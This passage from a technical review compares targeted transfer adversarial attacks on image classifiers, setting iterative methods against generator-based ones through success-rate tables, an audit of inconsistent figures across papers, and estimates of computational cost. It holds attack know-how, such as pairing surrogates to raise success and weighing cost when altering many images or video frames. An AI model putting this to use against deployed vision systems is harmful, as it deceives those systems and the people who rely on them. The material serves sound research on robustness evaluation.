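| Clean feature mixup | 26.1 | 34.7 |

The best of these is 11 points below TTP's published 45.87%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of target classes. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, clean feature mixup with the everywhere scheme scored nearly 6 points higher on average on the ten fixed classes than on random ones. A similar difference here would halve the gap to TTP, though M3D would still be about 40 points ahead.

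### Inception surrogates

Yang and colleagues compared the two families with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, using the same budget, images, targets and victims for both. They ran the Logit attack (300 steps) and C-GSP at ε = 16 on the 1,000 contest images, and reported the time each took per image. They first used eight fixed targets with one C-GSP network, then 1,000 target classes with 20 networks.

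| Victim | Logit, 8 targets (%) | C-GSP, 8 targets (%) | Logit, 1,000 targets (%) | C-GSP, 1,000 targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 5.6 | 66.9 | 4.7 | 35.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 6.5 | 66.6 | 2.4 | 37.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.7 | 41.6 | 1.2 | 25.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | 3.0 | 46.4 | 2.4 | 26.8 |
| GoogleNet | 0.8 | 40.0 | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5 | 45.0 | 0.8 | 26.6 |

C-GSP leads by at least 39 points on the eight targets and by at least 22 on the 1,000. The wider range of targets lowered its rate by about 20 points on most victims, partly because each network had to cover 50 classes instead of eight. Logit's low rates are credible, since Zhao and colleagues and Weng and colleagues also found rates between 2% and 5.3% from this surrogate. A ResNet surrogate does not guarantee a close result either, since Logit reached only 12.4% on DenseNet-201 from ResNet-152 in Yang and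 colleagues' tests, against 64.2% for C-GSP.

C-GSP's advantage largely disappears for random targets when it is compared with clean feature mixup plus the everywhere scheme. Using the same 1,000 images, budget and surrogate, Zeng and colleagues reached 25.6% on VGG-16, one point below C-GSP, and 40.3% on DenseNet-121, well above C-GSP's 26.8% on the larger DenseNet-201. The VGG comparison may slightly favour the iterative attack, because Zeng and colleagues' VGG-16 uses batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers, and Naseer and colleagues found that networks with it were easier to attack.

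Generators that specialise in one class can do far better. From Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121, Fang and colleagues reported 78.9% for CGNC fine-tuned separately for each of eight targets, but only 33.5% for TTP. The best iterative result falls between the two, but no paper appears to have tested clean feature mixup and a single-target generator on the same targets with an Inception surrogate. There also appears to be no matched test with a transformer surrogate, as these papers use transformers as victim models.

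### Four ResNets together

Zhao and colleagues also tested Logit and TTP with an ensemble of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, using the same ten targets and 1,000 images as in their single-surrogate test.

| Budget and victim | Logit, one ResNet (%) | Logit, four ResNets (%) | TTP, one ResNet (%) | TTP, four ResNets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16, DenseNet-121 | 75.9 | 99.4 | 79.6 | 92.9 |
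| ε = 16, VGG-16 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 78.6 | 89.6 |
| ε = 8, DenseNet-121 | 44.5 | 92.6 | 37.5 | 63.2 |
| ε = 8, VGG-16 | 46.8 | 87.0 | 46.7 | 66.2 |

The ensemble roughly doubles Logit's success rate at ε = 8 and, at ε = 16, moves Logit from slightly behind TTP to 6 to 8 points ahead. On DenseNet-121 at ε = 16, Logit's failure rate falls from 24.1% to 0.6%, and TTP's from 20.4% to 7.1%. The results at ε = 8 probably overstate Logit's lead because, as in the single-surrogate test, TTP's generators may have been trained for ε = 16. This does not affect the upper two rows.

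A simple model shows why averaging surrogates helps an iterative attack. Write the gradient from surrogate k as gₖ = c + sₖ, where c is the part that other classifiers share and sₖ is specific to that surrogate. The average over K surrogates is

(1/K) Σₖ gₖ = c + (1/K) Σₖ sₖ.

Averaging over K surrogates leaves the shared part c at its full length. If the specific parts sₖ have equal lengths and point in unrelated directions, their average is shorter by a factor of √K, or 2 for four surrogates. For example, if c has length 1 and each sₖ has length 3, the specific part is three times as long as the shared part with one surrogate and 1.5 times as long with four. Four ResNets have much in common, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

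A generator benefits from the same averaging, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that it gains less, because TTP may already learn fairly general features of the class from one surrogate. An iterative attack uses only one image, so that generality has to come from its surrogates.

Naseer and colleagues found that generators learned different features when trained on different networks of the same family. For the target "snowmobile", a generator trained on DenseNet-121 drew mainly the vehicle's blades, while one trained on DenseNet-169 emphasised pine trees in the background. The benefit of training on an ensemble varied by class. Moving from ResNet-50 to the ResNet ensemble raised TTP's success on VGG-16 from 56.7% to 85.1% for "grey owl" but left "bulldog" at about 63%. "Bulldog" accounts for about a third of the ensemble generator's remaining failures on VGG-16.

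TTP may also have a limit that adding surrogates can't remove. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, the ensemble generator reached 96.7% on ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates. Logit scored higher on a DenseNet-121 that was not among its surrogates. This could be because an iterative attack can keep adjusting an image until all four surrogates classify it as the target with high confidence, whereas a generator produces the image in one pass. The limit might instead come from TTP's matching loss, since the generator that Weng and colleagues trained with cross-entropy at a temperature of 5 reached 99.2% on its surrogate. The ensemble test did not include that generator.

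Poor surrogates can also work well together. Using VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 together raised TTP's success on ResNet-50 from 45.9% to 71.7%. None of the comparisons between the two families includes a Logit attack on those four networks, so they don't show whether an ensemble also lets iterative attacks catch up when every surrogate is a VGG.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by altering training images to mislead it and then teaching it to label them correctly. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested whether a small amount of this training makes a classifier a better surrogate. They used ResNet-50 networks trained against perturbations whose L2 length (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1) stayed within a given radius. A radius of 0.1 is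 tiny compared with the L2 length of about 24 that a perturbation of a 224 × 224 colour image can reach at ε = 16.

The attacks ran TMDI for 300 steps at ε = 16 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with random targets. The table gives the results for the logit loss.

| Victim | Ordinary ResNet-50 (%) | Radius 0.1 (%) | Radius 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
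| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

The gains at radius 0.1 are largest where an ordinary ResNet-50 does badly. Springer and colleagues attribute them to overlap between the features a slightly robust network uses and those of every ordinary network they tested. With more robust training, the network no longer uses many of the fragile features that ordinary classifiers use, so attacks on it no longer alter those features. This would explain the decline on convolutional victims at radius 1, although the two transformers were easier to attack at that radius.

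Changing the surrogate mattered more than changing the loss. Cross-entropy with the radius-0.1 surrogate beat the logit loss with an ordinary surrogate on all ten victims. With the radius-1 surrogate, cross-entropy beat the logit loss on seven of the eight convolutional victims, so the usual ranking of the two losses also depends on the surrogate.

Results with a radius of only 0.01 are less consistent. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, switching to a ResNet-50 trained at that radius raised Logit's success from 9.1% to 26.1% on Inception-v3 and from 70.0% to 78.6% on DenseNet-121, but lowered it from 61.9% to 55.9% on VGG-16. The smaller radius may be one reason VGG-16 did not show the large gain that Springer and colleagues found. Another is that Logit already did much better on VGG-16 with an ordinary surrogate in this test, which left less room for improvement.

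The strongest iterative attack, clean feature mixup with the everywhere scheme, gained little from the same surrogate. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, its average over four victims rose from 69.8% to 71.2%, while plain Logit's rose from 38.6% to 46.0%. Feature mixing and slight robustness may both steer the attack towards features that many classifiers share, in which case adding slight robustness to feature mixing would help little.

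Adversarially trained surrogates also help untargeted attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested such attacks on adversarially trained victims, using 2,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16. The victims' accuracy was 48.1% under attacks built on ordinary surrogates and less than 26.6% under attacks built on other adversarially trained networks. Because these attacks were untargeted, the results don't bear directly on the targeted ranking.

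None of these studies trained a generator on a slightly robust surrogate. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* and Zeng and colleagues' paper both include such surrogates, but use only an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate when comparing iterative attacks with TTP and C-GSP. An attacker who can choose any public surrogate has good reason to combine Logit with a slightly robust one. The 30-point gain on Inception-v3 at radius 0.1 is larger than TTP's 17-point lead over the improved Logit attacks on that victim. But the two figures come from different tests, and a generator might gain as much from the same surrogate.

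## Why the same baseline scores differently in different papers

Published success rates for the Logit attack on VGG-16 range from 3.5% to 72.5%, even among tests that all used a single ordinary ResNet surrogate, ε = 16 and 300 steps. Whether a generator appears better or worse than Logit can therefore depend on which figure it is compared with. C-GSP reached 45.9% on VGG-16 from ResNet-152, 13 times Logit's lowest rate but well below its highest. Differences in the surrogate's architecture and trained weights are probably the main cause of the spread, but no published experiment isolates the surrogate's effect.

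### The Logit scores side by side

The table gives Logit's targeted success rates in five papers.

| Paper | Surrogate | DenseNet (%) | VGG-16 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | Surrogate itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.4 | – |
| Springer and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 40.0 | 43.6 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-v2-152 | 12.4 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 95.7 |
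| Fang and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 95.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | – | 22.8 | 19.4 | 57.2 |

The papers differ in which victim model is easier to fool, as well as in the success rates. Zhao and colleagues fooled VGG-16 almost seven times as often as Inception-v3, while Yang and colleagues fooled VGG-16 about a third as often as Inception-v3. On Inception-v3, Yang and colleagues did slightly better than Zhao and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues did twice as well. A weak implementation of the attack would have lowered every rate, so the papers must differ in something besides the strength of the attack.

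The next table compares the settings behind three of the rows. Fang and colleagues took most of their Logit figures from Yang and colleagues, so the middle column covers both papers.

| Setting | Zhao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Step size | 2 | the inventors' setting | 1.6 |
| Added techniques | resizing, smoothing, momentum | the inventors' settings, with a smoothing kernel of 5 | momentum by default, details in the code |
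| Images | 1,000 contest images at 299 × 299 | 1,000 contest images | 1,000 contest images at 224 × 224 |
| Targets | one assigned label per image | eight fixed classes | one assigned label per image |
| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-v2-152 | ResNet-50, probably with newer weights |

The papers document every entry except the newer weights, which are inferred. The difference in step size should hardly matter, since Zhao and colleagues found the attack insensitive to it. Image size might matter more, but none of these papers tests its effect on Logit.

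Victim models with the same name can also be different networks. "VGG-16" may or may not include batch normalisation, which makes a network easier to attack. Zhao and colleagues used the batch-normalised version in their comparison with TTP, and probably in their other tests too. If the 2026 benchmark used the version without batch normalisation, that could account for part of the drop from 62.7% to 22.8%.

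### Where the CGNC paper's figures come from

The paper on CGNC, the text-guided generator, contains one of the starkest contrasts between the two families. From ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, Fang and colleagues list 12.7% for Logit, 64.2% for C-GSP and 85.7% for CGNC. Their results for that surrogate on undefended victims, averaged over eight target classes, are as follows:

| Victim | Logit (%) | SU (%) | C-GSP (%) | CGNC (%) |
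|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 37.7 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 33.3 | 51.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 20.3 | 34.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 12.7 | 16.1 | 64.2 | 85.7 |
| GoogleNet | 3.7 | 6.6 | 41.7 | 62.2 |
| VGG-16 | 9.2 | 14.3 | 45.9 | 63.4 |

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the averages over six unseen victims were 3.2% for Logit, 4.3% for SU, 42.7% for C-GSP and 52.8% for CGNC. The low Logit rates agree with the 2.9% to 5.3% that Zhao and colleagues measured with the same surrogate, so only the ResNet-152 results need explaining.

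Most of the Logit figures are identical to those in the older C-GSP paper. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, all seven match, including the rate on Inception-v3 itself. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, five of seven match. The rate on DenseNet changed from 12.4% to 12.7%, and the rate on VGG-16 changed from 3.5% to 9.2%. The reason for these two changes is unclear.

Early stopping does not explain the low scores. Yang and colleagues list 10 steps for the momentum attack, 20 for random resizing and 300 for Logit. With ResNet-152 as the source model, their times per image were about 185, 370 and 5,550 milliseconds, or 18.5 milliseconds per step for all three. The match is so exact that they may have calculated some of the times from the step counts, but they almost certainly intended to use those counts.

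The target classes are also an unlikely cause. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of targets from eight to 1,000 with an Inception-v3 surrogate, Logit's success rate fell on all six victim models, so the eight classes were, if anything, easier than average. The larger DenseNet can't explain much either, because CGNC scored only 3 points lower on DenseNet-201 than on DenseNet-121.

That leaves the surrogate as the most likely explanation. ResNet-v2-152 is much deeper than ResNet-50 and uses a revised design that applies normalisation and activation before each convolution instead of after it. Fang and colleagues also tested SU, a newer attack that builds on Logit. It reached only 16.1% on DenseNet-121 and averaged 12.8% over the six victims. In the GAKer paper, SU averaged 41.7% over seven unseen models from ResNet-50. The two averages cover different victims and targets, but the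 low scores from ResNet-v2-152 are evidently not just an error in the inherited Logit row. Running Logit from both surrogates with the same program would show how much of the gap the choice of surrogate causes.

Fang and colleagues attribute the weak results to iterative attacks overfitting the surrogate. That fits their data, in which Logit reaches 95.7% on ResNet-152 but scores low on the other models. But iterative attacks with the same loss and step count transfer well from ResNet-50, so the overfitting depends on the surrogate and is not inherent to iterative attacks.

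### Inherited figures for generators

The C-GSP column in the same table also mixes old and new measurements, which affects CGNC's apparent lead. Yang and colleagues measured C-GSP's 64.2% on DenseNet-201, but Fang and colleagues list it under DenseNet-121, and their abstract reports a 21.46-point improvement from that comparison. On DenseNet-201, where CGNC reached 82.7%, the lead is 18.5 points.

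The effect is probably larger with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The table lists C-GSP at 46.4% on DenseNet-121, but this is again the figure Yang and colleagues reported for DenseNet-201. In a separate test of defences, Fang and colleagues measured C-GSP at 53.4% on DenseNet-121 after light JPEG compression. Compression would not normally help an attack, so C-GSP's success rate there without the defence is probably at least 53%, which would cut CGNC's lead from 17 points to 10 or less.

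Fang and colleagues report much lower C-GSP success rates than the original paper for two other victims, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. With Inception-v3 as the source model, their rates are 46.6% and 36.7%, compared with 66.9% and 66.6% in the original. Using the original figures raises C-GSP's average over the six victims from 42.7% to 51.1% and reduces CGNC's lead from 10.1 points to 1.7. With ResNet-152 as the source model, the lead falls from 17.9 points to 11.4. Fang and colleagues may have had good reason to remeasure these two victims, such as using copies with different weights, but then the other four C-GSP figures and the Logit row needed remeasuring too.

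TTP's scores also vary between papers. It averaged 46.0% over six victims in Yang and colleagues' tests and 31.1% in Fang and colleagues', both with Inception-v3 as the source model and eight targets. Against ResNet-152 alone, the rates were 39.4% and 16.4%. One of the six victims differs between the papers, and the eight targets may differ as well. Since the same generator's average can differ by 15 points between papers, a 10-point margin between two generators means little.

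Later generator papers have been slow to adopt stronger iterative baselines. M3D reused TTP's old baselines, and GAKer used SU. CGNC was compared with Logit, SU and several older attacks, but not with the much stronger clean feature mixup, which had appeared in 2023.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate unless stated otherwise. The table gives targeted success rates (%) on the eight undefended models among their 13 victim models. TTP, M3D and SIM are generator-based attacks, and the other four are iterative. ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin are transformers or hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks.

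| Model | Logit | Clean feature mixup | Everywhere | L2T | TTP | M3D | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.2 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 88.5 | 69.4 |
| VGG-16 | 22.8 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 80.5 | 71.8 | 89.2 | 51.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 16.7 | 62.9 | 72.7 | 88.6 | 52.4 | 79.8 | 43.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 44.5 | 79.4 | 32.8 | 59.0 | 15.7 |
| ViT | 2.4 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 41.5 | 8.0 | 32.5 | 12.2 |
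| PiT | 5.5 | 38.1 | 46.0 | 75.3 | 12.6 | 35.8 | 12.8 |
| Visformer | 24.7 | 63.7 | 72.6 | 93.6 | 47.8 | 76.4 | 40.4 |
| Swin | 10.5 | 46.0 | 54.7 | 84.3 | 30.5 | 60.5 | 24.6 |
| Average without ResNet-50 | 14.6 | 47.6 | 54.0 | 77.6 | 36.6 | 61.9 | 28.7 |

SIM (semantic injection module) comes from a generator guided by an additional image of the target concept. Li, Ma and Jiang (2025) argued in *AIM* that earlier generators concentrated on avoiding overfitting and neglected such extra information about the target. In this table, SIM scores lower than TTP on every undefended model except ViT and PiT.

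Logit's 57.2% on ResNet-50 is the strangest figure, because the attack had 300 steps and full access to this network, and targeted attacks almost always succeed under those conditions. Leaving out random resizing would explain poor transfer, but it should make ResNet-50, the surrogate, easier to fool. Clean feature mixup and several other attacks fooled the same network almost every time, so it is not especially resistant.

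The logit loss alone does not seem to be responsible, because Weng and colleagues' Logit Margin attack, which rescales the logits before applying cross-entropy, scored almost the same as Logit on every model, including 56.5% on ResNet-50. The two attacks probably share something in the benchmark's code that works badly with this surrogate.

Older results from the same project support this. *TransferAttack* (Wang, Yin and colleagues) lists Logit at 99.0% and Logit Margin at 100.0% on ResNet-18, which appears to be the surrogate for that table. Whatever went wrong with ResNet-50 did not affect these earlier tests.

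Newer weights may partly explain the difference in scores. Wang and colleagues recommend the updated ResNet weights in torchvision, a standard library of trained image models, noting that stronger data augmentation during training made these networks more robust. If they used the updated weights themselves, their ResNet-50 differed from the one in the 2020 and 2021 papers. That would also fit the lower rate on VGG-16 and the higher one on Inception-v3 as victim models. This is still an inference, but running the benchmark's code with the old weights would test it.

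### Whether the generators shared the surrogate

The benchmark attacks from ResNet-50 by default, and its tables for Logit, clean feature mixup and the everywhere attack list that surrogate. The table for generators lists none. The generators seem not to have trained on the ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues used as a victim. TTP reached 71.1% on it and about the same on VGG-16, and M3D's scores on the two were also close. A generator normally does much better on its own surrogate. TTP reached 97% on the ResNet-50 it trained on in Naseer and colleagues' tests, and 96.2% on ResNet-18 in the older *TransferAttack* results.

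One explanation is that the generators were trained against a ResNet-50 with the old weights and then tested on one with the new weights. This is consistent with TTP's rates on VGG-16 and Inception-v3, which are only 4 to 7 points below those that earlier papers measured with the released ResNet-50 generators. However, generators trained against another surrogate, such as a DenseNet, could produce similar rates.

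The target classes probably differ too. TTP and M3D need a separate generator for each target class, and the contest images have targets from across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues are unlikely to have trained hundreds of generators for each method, so their generator results probably cover only a few classes.

These doubts limit what we can conclude about the two families from the table. TTP beats Logit by 22 points on average and loses to clean feature mixup by 11. M3D beats the everywhere attack by 8. If the surrogates or targets were different, any of these gaps could be partly an artefact. The gap between TTP and Logit is the least reliable because Logit performed so poorly on its own surrogate.

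The older results are somewhat easier to interpret, since TTP's high rate on ResNet-18 suggests that it used the same surrogate as the iterative attacks. *TransferAttack* reports averages over seven unseen, undefended models of 12.5% for Logit, 20.2% for TTP and 31.0% for clean feature mixup. Clean feature mixup beats TTP on all seven, by 4 to 20 points. In Zeng and colleagues' matched tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, clean feature mixup with the everywhere scheme also beat TTP on all four victim models.

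L2T, the strongest attack in the 2026 tables, was designed for untargeted use. It chooses new image transformations as the attack proceeds. It averages 77.6% and beats M3D on every unseen model except VGG-16, six of the seven. L2T also beats the everywhere attack on all eight undefended models in Wang and colleagues' table, although they write that the everywhere attack leads on nearly all models and that attacks designed for targeted use generally outperform untargeted ones. A researcher who chooses a baseline from the text alone could therefore miss the best one.

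The same name can refer to different attacks, as well as to different models. SU beat Logit on all 12 pairs of surrogate and unseen victim in the tests by Fang and colleagues, but lost to it on all seven unseen, undefended models in the 2026 benchmark. Fang and colleagues chose the version of SU that uses the logit loss, while Wang and colleagues describe SU as using cross-entropy, so the two papers may have tested different attacks. This would explain the reversal, because cross-entropy performs much worse than the logit loss over 300 steps.

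### How the choice of target changes the ranking

Some disagreement comes from the target classes. Cross-entropy and the logit loss swap places as the target moves down the classifier's ranking for the unaltered image, and the full results from Zhao and colleagues show how quickly:

| Target's rank | Cross-entropy (%) | Po+Trip (%) | Logit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
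| 200th | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1,000th | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

From the easiest target to the hardest, Logit keeps 63% of its success rate, Po+Trip keeps 46% and cross-entropy keeps 28%. Most of the change in their order happens among the highest-ranked targets. From the 200th rank onwards, Logit stays 25 to 28 points ahead of cross-entropy, even as both attacks weaken.

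Cross-entropy may lead on the easiest targets because it pushes against rival classes, and the main obstacle there is usually the original class. For a distant target, the attack has to build evidence for a class that hardly resembles the photograph, and steadily raising that class's logit seems to work better. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

When attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, results for the 500th-ranked targets are within 1.5 points of those for the contest's assigned targets. Assigned and random targets therefore seem to give results typical of middle-ranked targets. A fixed set of classes also includes targets of many ranks, because "fire truck" may rank high for a photograph of a bus and low for one of an owl. Rank alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Logit scores 12% in one paper and 72% in another.

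The choice of target classes still affects the score. With the same surrogate and images, Logit's success rate on VGG-16 rose from 62.7% with assigned targets to 72.5% with the ten fixed ones, while on DenseNet-121 it rose only from 72.5% to 75.9%. In one paper, Yang and colleagues report Logit rates from Inception-v3 to VGG-16 of 1.5% in the main test with eight targets, 0.8% with 1,000 targets and 4.4% in the test of smaller budgets, all at ε = 16. Differences of this size can reverse a close ranking, but they can't make a strong attack look weak.

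### Rules for fairer tests

Two earlier benchmarks proposed rules that would prevent some of these problems, although their main tests measure only untargeted success. TA-Bench, the 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues, has three main rules:

- Test every attack from many surrogates. TA-Bench uses ten, including transformers, and reports the average, best and worst result across them.
- Give each victim its normal preprocessing, which the attacker is assumed not to know.
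- Add a new technique to a strong optimiser before judging it. A technique may look useful on a plain iterative attack but add nothing that random resizing doesn't already provide.

Li and colleagues searched through combinations of existing techniques to find a strong optimiser. The best combination added random noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used a form of momentum. It cut the victims' accuracy to 42.4% on average over all ten surrogates. Adding more techniques usually helped, but adding Admix, which blends in other images, weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 44.1%. The comparisons of FDA with a momentum attack did not follow this third rule, since neither attack used random resizing.

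The other set of rules comes from *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022). Zhengyu Zhao also led the work on the Logit attack. They tested 23 attacks against nine defences on 5,000 ImageNet images, but left out targeted success because most of the attacks achieve little of it. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps, giving similar attacks equally favourable settings, measuring how visible the changes to the images are with more than one metric, and testing against a diverse set of defences.

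The plot matters because no single step count suits every attack. In their untargeted tests, three momentum attacks converged within 10 steps, and running them longer sometimes made them worse. Targeted attacks with the logit loss still improve after 100 steps. A benchmark that gave both kinds of attack 10 steps, or both 300, would handicap one of them. A curve in the early generator papers would also have shown that the iterative baselines were weak, because those attacks were still improving when they stopped.

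The rule about equal settings comes from a test of five attacks that alter the image before each step. Newer attacks averaged gradients over several altered copies, but the papers that introduced them had compared them with random resizing on a single copy. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave all five attacks the same number of copies, random resizing, the oldest, always came first. Comparisons of targeted attacks also need equal settings. The everywhere scheme processes ten images per step and plain Logit processes one, so a fair test of the scheme's idea would let Logit average over ten resized copies.

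Testing against more baselines does not make up for running them with poor settings. According to the 2022 study's survey of earlier comparisons, Naseer and colleagues had tested TTP directly against ten other attacks, the most for any of the 23 attacks. But their iterative baselines probably all stopped after 20 steps or fewer, so the comparison did not show how strong such attacks could become.

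Attacks with the same ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change, can also differ in visibility. The 2022 study found large differences between such attacks on other measures of how noticeable the changes were. This could matter for generators, whose patterns often resemble the target class. If a person can spot TTP's perturbation more easily than Logit's at ε = 16, a test that matches only ε gives TTP an advantage that the success rate does not show.

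In their 2026 benchmark, which covers targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues also recommend using current model weights and saving each altered image in a standard format before testing it. A saved image normally stores whole-number pixel values, whereas an attack in memory can use fractions. With a step size of 1.6, a single step can change a pixel value from 120 to 121.6, which is rounded to 122 in the saved file. This rounding is small relative to a budget of ε = 16, but larger relative to ε = 4. Papers that test images without saving them first are measuring images that an attacker could not submit in an ordinary image file.

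## The cost in computation and data

Iterative attacks need less computation than generator-based ones when the attacker wants to alter few images, but more when there are many. For 1,000 images and ten target classes, training TTP's generators takes roughly seven times as much computation as running the Logit attack for 300 steps. For the 49,950 images per target in TTP's test, the Logit attack would need over seven times as much as TTP. No published comparison of the two families appears to match total computation deliberately, though one comes close by coincidence. Generators also need training images, which can be paintings.

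### What the attacker pays for

An attacker must train a separate generator for each surrogate and, if the generators are single-target, for each target class as well. Once trained, a generator needs very little computation for each new image. An iterative attack needs no advance training, but it takes hundreds of passes through the surrogate for each image, and as many again to aim the same image at a second target.

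Zhao and colleagues report that 300 steps of the Logit attack take about three seconds per image, or about 10 milliseconds per step, when running 20 images at a time on a P100 graphics processor. Naseer and colleagues trained each TTP generator for 20 passes through its 50,000 source images. They give no training time, so comparing the two attacks requires a common unit.

A convenient unit of computation is the surrogate pass, in which one image is run through the surrogate and the gradient is computed back to its pixels. Both attacks spend much of their time on this operation. If they share a surrogate, counting passes largely removes the effects of its size and the hardware's speed from the comparison.

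### The break-even point

Suppose a generator trains on S source images for E epochs and sends c altered versions of each image through the surrogate. An iterative attack runs for T steps and processes k images per step. The two use the same number of surrogate passes when the attacker alters

N = (S × E × c) / (T × k)

images per target. TTP alters each source image and an augmented copy, so c = 2 and training takes 50,000 × 20 × 2 = 2 million passes per target. The Logit attack uses 300 passes per image and breaks even at about 6,700 images. The everywhere scheme of Zeng and colleagues processes ten images per step for 200 steps, or 2,000 passes per image, and breaks even at 1,000.

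These figures are estimates from published settings, not measurements. The table applies them to three kinds of test, in millions of surrogate passes.

| Test | TTP (training) | Logit, 300 steps | Everywhere scheme, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, each with all ten targets | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| 49,950 images for each of ten targets | 20 | 150 | 999 |
| 1,000 images, each with one random target | about 1,260 | 0.3 | 2 |

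The top row shows Zhao and colleagues' direct comparison. Logit came within 4 to 6 points of TTP at ε = 16 with about a seventh of the surrogate passes. With TTP's budget, Logit could have run for 2,000 steps per image, or averaged its gradient over six or seven resized copies at each of 300 steps. The published comparisons with TTP include neither version, so Logit's success rate at equal computation is unknown.

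The same row fits the test by Zeng and colleagues if they paired every image with every target, as the all-source setting implies. In that case, the everywhere scheme and TTP happened to use about the same number of surrogate passes. Combined with clean feature mixup, the everywhere scheme beat TTP on all four victim models, and a larger computing budget is unlikely to explain that lead.

In TTP's own test (the middle row), 2 million passes spread over 49,950 images would allow an iterative attack only 40 steps per image. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, Logit reached 29.3% after 20 steps and 63.3% after 100, while TTP reached 81.6% in its own test. TTP would very probably win at equal computation, although the Logit and TTP results used different images and targets.

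The iterative baselines in TTP's original table stopped far too early, but on a test of that size they still used substantial computation. An attack that stops after 20 steps uses about 1 million passes per target, half of what TTP's training uses.

Few attackers need 50,000 still images that a model mistakes for a fire truck, but it is more plausible that an attacker would need to alter many frames of video. At 30 frames per second, an attacker who alters every frame separately reaches 6,700 images in less than four minutes of video. A generator also suits an attacker who has to alter images as they arrive, because it needs only one pass per image. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this advantage even though their own attack has the higher success rate.

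The bottom row shows the opposite extreme. If 1,000 images each have a target drawn at random from 1,000 classes, the targets will cover about 632 different classes. An attacker using TTP would have to train about 632 generators, most of them for only one or two images.

### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is the generator. During training, each source image and its augmented copy pass through both the generator and the surrogate, and the attacker also computes gradients for the generator's weights. If the generator needs as much computation per image as the surrogate, including it more than doubles the computation for training.

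TTP also sends a picture of the target class through the surrogate for every source image. This pass needs no gradient, so it takes perhaps half as much computation as a full pass. Including it raises the Logit attack's break-even point from 6,700 images to about 8,300.

Training the generator for fewer epochs would lower the break-even point. On the stylised VGG-16, TTP already beat GAP and CDA after one epoch. One epoch takes 100,000 passes, which would put the break-even point at about 330 images, but Naseer and colleagues do not report how a one-epoch generator performs on ordinary victims. Stopping the iterative attack sooner raises the break-even point. At 100 steps, Logit keeps most of its success on DenseNet-121, and a fully trained TTP generator breaks even only at 20,000 images.

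The break-even point could therefore be anywhere from a few hundred images to tens of thousands, depending on how large a drop in success rate the attacker will accept. Plotting success rate against total surrogate passes for both attacks would show this tradeoff more clearly than any single number.

Using an ensemble of four surrogates changes the estimate little, because it multiplies the surrogate passes of both attacks by four. Switching to a different surrogate favors iterative attacks, which can start immediately, while a generator has to be retrained. Released generators favor generator-based attacks, because anyone who wants one of the ten classes covered by the TTP generators for ResNet-50 can download the generator and skip the training.

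At 10 milliseconds per pass, TTP's 2 million passes would take 5.6 hours. As a rough check, *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of one M3D generator at about ten hours and 50,000 images. The two times are of the same order, and M3D should take longer because it also retrains two surrogates.

S4ST is an iterative attack that randomly rescales the image, or blocks of it, before each gradient step. It averaged 83.0% on the contest images and took 1.45 seconds per image. The previous best attack of this type averaged 68.8% and took about 5.6 seconds, so a slower attack isn't necessarily stronger. S4ST could alter 1,000 images in 24 minutes or, assuming similar hardware, about 25,000 in the ten hours it takes to train one M3D generator.

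Liu and colleagues also report that S4ST transfers better than attacks trained on 50,000 to 1.2 million images. Their paper comes closer than most to weighing an attack's success against the computation and data it uses, but it doesn't hold those amounts equal across attacks. Zhao and colleagues had already called in 2021 for a fuller discussion of training time, attack time, hardware and data.

### Covering many target classes

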